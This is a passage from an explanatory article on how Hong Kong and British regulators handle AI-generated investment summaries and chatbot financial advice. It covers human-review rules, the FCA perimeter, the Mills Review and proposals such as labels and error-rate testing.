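| The same text with "consider trimming" | Yes | No, but the rules on investment recommendations apply |
| A chat reply that advises a customer on her own holdings | Yes | No, but the advice must be suitable |

FINRA, for comparison, only suggests that people validate a model's output, apart from its existing rules on advance approval.

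Hong Kong's tone has become less strict since 2024, at least on AI agents. In the summer of 2026, the SFC surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in the city. According to *香港证监会：人工智能应用日益普及* (2026), from the news service 智通财经, six of the institutions (30%) already used agents in their operations and another five (25%) were testing them. When it published the results on November 2, the SFC said controls should be proportionate to an application's authority and potential impact, rather than require human approval of every output or action.

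Julia Leung, the SFC's chief executive, said the same day that reviewing each intermediate step of an agent's work was impractical, and promised guidance based on principles (金融界's *梁凤仪：香港金融中介机构应用AI规模及速度日渐提升* (2026)). She would first let firms give agents more freedom in back-office work and other tasks that are easy to reverse. Investment advice, portfolio decisions and trading would need stricter safeguards. The guidance will draw on trials in a regulatory sandbox, where firms test AI products under supervision. Linklaters' *Asia Financial Regulatory Bulletin April 2026* (2026) reports that Hong Kong's regulators had opened the sandbox to firms other than banks.

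These remarks do not withdraw the 2024 requirement. An agent's intermediate step, such as choosing which filing to open, differs from the text a customer reads. The SFC also repeated the circular's message in a 2026 notice on cybersecurity, according to Davis Polk's *Hong Kong SFC calls for enhanced cybersecurity measures to combat AI-enabled cyberattacks*. But the statement about "every output" is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the circular, and a broker could reasonably ask the SFC whether general market summaries still need a reviewer. The press reports on the survey mention no firm that the SFC has penalized over AI-written text.

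### The case for and against mandatory review

People can notice discrepancies that nobody programmed the software to check. A reviewer who follows airlines would have known in 2008 that United's shares were not trading at 97 cents. Detectors often miss an invented reason for a price fall, and reviewers may be better at questioning it. A duty to review also keeps firms from publishing more than they can read, which might lead them to drop explanations for obscure shares.

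Accountability is another argument for human review. The SFC's chairman, Kelvin Wong, said in October 2026 that firms can delegate tasks but not responsibility, and that major decisions affecting clients' interests need effective human oversight (证券时报's *首份AI应用调查，香港证监会划四大监管重点* (2026)). This supports putting someone in charge of the system, but does not imply that someone must read each text. ESMA holds managers just as responsible without requiring such review.

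The main objection to human review is that reviewers may not read carefully. The SFC warns that humanlike text can lead users to accept it without critical evaluation, and this applies to tired reviewers too. Suppose 6% of a broker's 2,000 daily drafts contain an error, and a detector catches 80% of those 120 drafts, leaving 24. A reviewer who independently caught 80% of the remaining errors would leave about five, while one who trusted the detector and caught only 40% would leave about 14.

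Reviewers also find it harder to stay attentive as models improve. At three minutes per draft, a reviewer reads 110 drafts in a Hong Kong trading day. If only one draft in 1,000 were faulty, the reviewer would see one about every nine working days. A firm can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors among the drafts, which would be more informative than a record of someone clicking "approve".

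The cost of review could also lead brokers to stop offering summaries. Their customers might then ask a general chatbot, whose answers nobody reviews and the circular does not cover. How often this would happen is unknown, but the possibility weakens the case for applying the rule to every short news summary.

Human review before publication is easiest to justify when a text suggests a trade or advises a particular person. Such texts are fewer than general summaries, each can do more harm, and a qualified person can judge whether the advice is sensible better than a figure-matching program can. For general summaries, requiring automatic checks of every finished text and human checks of a sample would probably prevent more errors for the same money. It would also close the gap that ESMA leaves between checking a model's sources and checking its output after delivery.

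## Britain's debate over chatbots outside financial regulation

Robinhood offers its digests in Britain, so a British investor who wonders why a share fell can read the broker's summary or ask ChatGPT. She might read in both the false claim that the invented company with $412 million in revenue has cut its forecast, and the same model may have written both answers. But the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the broker, while a company that only runs a general-purpose chatbot is outside its remit.

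The perimeter is regulators' term for the boundary between activities that need authorization and those that don't. Parliament and the government set it, and the FCA can only recommend changes.

### How British law defines regulated advice

British law regulates activities rather than types of company. A firm needs authorization if it carries on a listed activity, involving a listed kind of investment, "by way of business". In *The Mills Review*, Mills (2026) explains that this means continuously and for commercial purposes. Most of the list is in the Regulated Activities Order 2001, according to informal advice from the FCA through the DRCF (2025), a forum of British regulators.

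One listed activity is advising an investor on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment. Since 2018 the definition has been narrower for most authorized firms. They give regulated advice only when they make a personal recommendation, as under the EU's MiFID II.

A plain report that shares fell 6% after a forecast cut is therefore not regulated advice, even if the cut never happened. A reply telling a 67-year-old to hold fewer of the shares is a personal recommendation. "Consider trimming", shown to every reader, is harder to classify. It probably isn't regulated advice if it comes from a broker, because it isn't personal, but it could be if it comes from a company without authorization, because it concerns the merits of selling a particular share. Newspapers have an exclusion broadly like the American one for publishers.

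Since April 2026, authorized firms have also been able to apply to offer targeted support, which means suggestions made to a group of customers with common characteristics. A firm might suggest a diversified fund to customers who hold a lot of cash and no investments. Targeted support is less personal than advice, and Mills expects it to reach more consumers than traditional advice, which roughly 9% get.

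### The same text under two sets of rules

In its March 2026 perimeter report, the FCA says people who use general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT or Claude "aren't receiving regulated advice". It warns that these tools can give misleading, outdated or inaccurate information. It says a model that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice "likely falls within the perimeter". The FCA lists general chatbots among the issues outside its perimeter, but not among those for which it wants the law changed.

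| | A British broker's summary | The same text from a general chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the text | The FCA's rules, including the Consumer Duty | General consumer law |
| Accountability inside the company | A senior manager can be personally accountable to the FCA | No equivalent |
| Complaints | The Financial Ombudsman, which is free to use | The company, then the courts |
| Compensation if the company fails | Possibly, from an official scheme | None |

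The Consumer Duty requires authorized firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Their products must meet customers' needs and offer fair value, and their communications must help customers make "effective, timely and properly informed decisions". A summary that reports an invented forecast cut hinders such decisions, whether or not it counts as advice. The duty requires firms to do what a prudent firm would do, so a single hallucination would not necessarily breach it, but a broker that had never tested its summaries would have a weak defense.

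A broker remains responsible when another company supplies its AI, so it would have to answer to the FCA for a sentence that OpenAI's model wrote in its digest. Nobody would have to answer to the FCA if the same model gave an investor that sentence in ChatGPT.

This difference matters most for ordinary market summaries. The Consumer Duty covers everything a broker tells its retail customers. A chatbot company, however, would come under financial regulation only if it carried on a listed activity such as advice, and describing a company's results is not a listed activity.

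### What the Mills Review found

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. His review, published in July 2026, drew on 140 written submissions and new consumer research.

Mills reports that about 26% of consumers trust general-purpose tools for financial advice, and that few know the formal routes to redress will not apply. ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation* cites a 2025 Lloyds index in which 56% of adults had used AI for financial advice in the previous year. If the two surveys are comparable, at least 30% of adults have used AI for this purpose without trusting it. They may not be comparable, because "financial advice" could mean anything from a budgeting tip to choosing a pension.

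There is less evidence on accuracy. The consumer group Which? tested six AI tools on common money questions and found "inaccurate, unclear and risky advice", according to MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?*. In one example from PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice*, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot told users they could put £25,000 into an ISA, a tax-free account with an annual limit of £20,000. Newer models may well get this right. Neither article gives an error rate for explanations of share prices.

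Mills concludes that the existing framework "remains sound" and advises the FCA not to rush to write rules for AI. Firms that responded wanted clarity on how the current rules apply rather than new rules. The pace of change also supports this view, since developers released more than 20 frontier models during the review, and a rule written around the first could have been out of date by the time the last came out.

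Flexible rules do not help against a company they do not cover, and Mills recognizes this weakness in the argument. He finds that the Consumer Duty works well while AI only supports people's decisions, but that the regulatory perimeter is under pressure even then, because general chatbots shape what people understand and choose without clearly carrying on a regulated activity. He also expects chatbot companies' business models to change. If a company began to take referral fees from brokers or let them pay for prominent placement, it would be doing something close to regulated business, and might establish the practice before regulators reacted.

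His first recommendation is therefore a review of general-purpose models outside the perimeter. It would examine how people use these models for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm could result, and how the "by way of business" test applies to the models. The FCA would then change its guidance, recommend changing the law or leave things as they are.

Mills recommends this review within three to six months, which means by early January 2027, and leaves the decision to the FCA's board and executives. PYMNTS reported this recommendation as a deadline the FCA had given itself.

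### The FCA's response in October 2026

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the FCA's response on October 19 in a speech at a Bloomberg event (Rusu, 2026, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*). The FCA was building six of the seven recommendations into existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The article does not name the seventh, so it is unclear whether the perimeter review is among the six.

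Rusu also asked providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice. The FCA set no deadline and has little power to require them, since these companies are outside its remit.

Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) describes Rusu as a board member and reports her view that the boundary between regulated and unregulated AI advice is blurring. She said the FCA's answer was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear. Mills, however, wants lawyers to examine how the boundary applies to a conversation with a chatbot. This suggests that the law itself is unclear, so explaining the existing boundary to consumers may not be enough.

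Many consumers are confused about their recourse when they take advice from a chatbot. In an April survey of 5,026 users of retail financial services, the FCA's researchers described someone who had received investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool. EconoTimes reports that only 40% correctly answered that this person had no formal route to recourse. Professional Adviser attributes the 40% figure to people who use AI for advice, but EconoTimes gives a fuller account of the survey.

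On the day of the speech, the FCA also published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives authorized firms examples of good and poor practice. The examples cover matters such as testing results across customer groups and assigning responsibility, and they add no new requirements. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) describes them as help in applying the existing framework. Firms still have reason to take them seriously, because Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect enforcement over failings the FCA detected at more than 200 companies.

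In November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for AI agents, addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Authorized firms must communicate transparently with customers about these products, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (2026). The FCA's expectations are largely non-binding on technology companies it has not authorized.

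### Is some chatbot advice already regulated?

Gareth Fatchett, of the law firm FS Legal Solicitors, thinks the FCA may be overlooking a breach of existing law. In August, *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026) challenged the regulator's position that users of general-purpose models do not receive regulated advice. His firm tested that position by asking several widely available models for financial advice. A breach would be serious because carrying on a regulated activity without authorization is a crime.

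The wording of the law supports his view, because it defines regulated activities by what a company does rather than what it designed its product for. Mills himself writes that the FCA can regulate a listed activity whether a bank, a technology firm "or even a dentist" carries it out. If a user gives her age and savings and the chatbot tells her to sell a particular share, the answer looks like advice on the merits of selling. The FCA's distinction between general tools and tools built for advice is hard to find in the legal definition. Companies without authorization also don't benefit from the narrower test that most brokers have had since 2018.

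Fatchett concedes "genuine legal complications", and the "by way of business" test is probably the largest. A chatbot company plainly runs a business, and many users pay for subscriptions. A company that answers such questions every day, for money, seems to meet Mills's description of the test, though it could argue, as it might in the United States, that its business is software rather than advice. No court appears to have ruled on this for a chatbot.

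It is also unclear whether the company "advises" anyone when no employee chose or saw the answer. A model can't be the adviser, because AI systems have no legal personality. A court could reasonably attribute the answer to the company, as the Canadian tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot. But many of these companies are American, and the 2001 order excludes some advice that overseas firms give to British customers who approach them.

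Proof would also be difficult because a chatbot's answers vary. A few tests can show that a chatbot sometimes recommends a trade, but a regulator would want to know how often it does so and what leads users to those recommendations.

Fatchett's argument is strong enough that the FCA should explain its legal reasoning instead of only stating its conclusion. But the argument would not help the investor who read about an invented forecast cut, because she asked why the share fell and received a false statement of fact, not advice on the merits of selling.

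### Extending the perimeter

If Parliament brought general chatbots under financial regulation, their operators would have a legal reason to test financial answers and correct known faults, and users could gain access to the Ombudsman. The effect on accuracy would depend on how Parliament defined the regulated activity. A rule limited to personal recommendations would leave out market summaries, while one covering every statement about an investment would include them, along with answers to a student's question about how shares work.

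A company might also respond by refusing financial questions. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people ask a chatbot why a share fell, and 3% get a false answer. Blocking such questions would remove 30 false answers along with 970 sound ones. If 300 of these people then turned to social media posts, and 20% of the posts were wrong, 60 people would read something false. An estimate of the effect on accuracy therefore has to include what people would read instead.

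People who cannot afford an adviser are the most likely to lose help. Mills proposes a publicly backed AI service to improve people's financial capability, which could eventually replace some of that help.

Regulated firms have the clearest interest in extending regulation to chatbots. They told Mills that the rules stop them from offering support as personal as an unregulated chatbot's. *AI and retail investment*, by the crowdfunding trade association UKCFA, argues that the danger is that regulated firms will use AI responsibly and "lose traction with investors", rather than that they will use it badly. The association's members compete for those investors, but the incentive it describes is real. A broker that pays people to check its summaries and withholds doubtful ones will look slower and less helpful than a chatbot that answers everything.

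Regulators could also narrow the gap by letting regulated firms do more. The ABI, which represents British insurers, wants simple advice services as a safer alternative to unregulated AI, but says the FCA's plans do not yet make these services commercially viable. Mills suggests that targeted support could become more individual once models make fewer errors. Giving firms this freedom would improve access without driving anyone away from chatbots, but it would not make the chatbots more accurate.

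Mills also describes an option short of full authorization. Under the Designated Activities Regime, the Treasury can regulate an activity without requiring every company that does it to become an authorized firm. It could designate personal recommendations about particular investments, and the rules could then require testing, records and a way to complain. This would suit a company whose chatbot mostly answers questions unrelated to investing better than full authorization would.

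### Requiring labels

Labels are cheap and would leave access almost unchanged. They would not make answers more accurate, and most young investors in the FCA's July survey already knew that AI makes mistakes. A label would be more useful if it read "If this answer costs you money, you cannot complain to the Financial Ombudsman", because most people in the April survey did not know this.

Such a label might help competition slightly by giving regulated firms credit for the protection they offer. It could also mislead readers into thinking that a broker's digest is more accurate because the broker is regulated, which no published error rate supports.

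A company that follows a voluntary request to label its answers prominently may lose users to one that doesn't. The FCA could ask for help from the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law. Mills wants the FCA to have some of these enforcement powers itself.

### Waiting for evidence

Waiting to regulate chatbots preserves access to them and avoids writing rules for models that will soon be replaced. Accuracy could also improve in the meantime, because newer models have quickly reduced some kinds of error. But chatbot companies do not have to use their best models for free users or test financial answers separately, and regulated firms would continue to bear costs that unregulated competitors avoid.

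Early in 2026 a committee of MPs warned that the authorities' approach exposed consumers and the financial system to "potentially serious harm", according to Freshfields (2026). The committee asked the FCA for comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to firms' use of AI. The October examples partly meet that request, but guidance for authorized firms does not apply to general chatbots.

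The more basic problem is that Mills wants intervention to depend on evidence such as observed harm to consumers, but losses from false summaries leave little trace. People who have no ombudsman to complain to also file no complaints for a regulator to count. A lack of recorded harm would therefore be weak evidence that chatbots are safe.

The FCA could collect better evidence without new powers. Each month, its staff could put the same few hundred questions about listed companies to the main chatbots and to brokers' assistants, compare the answers with the companies' own announcements, and publish the error rates. The case for regulating the chatbots' summaries would be much weaker if they proved as accurate as the brokers' assistants. If they proved far worse, Parliament would have a reason to act even if no one had been found who had lost money.
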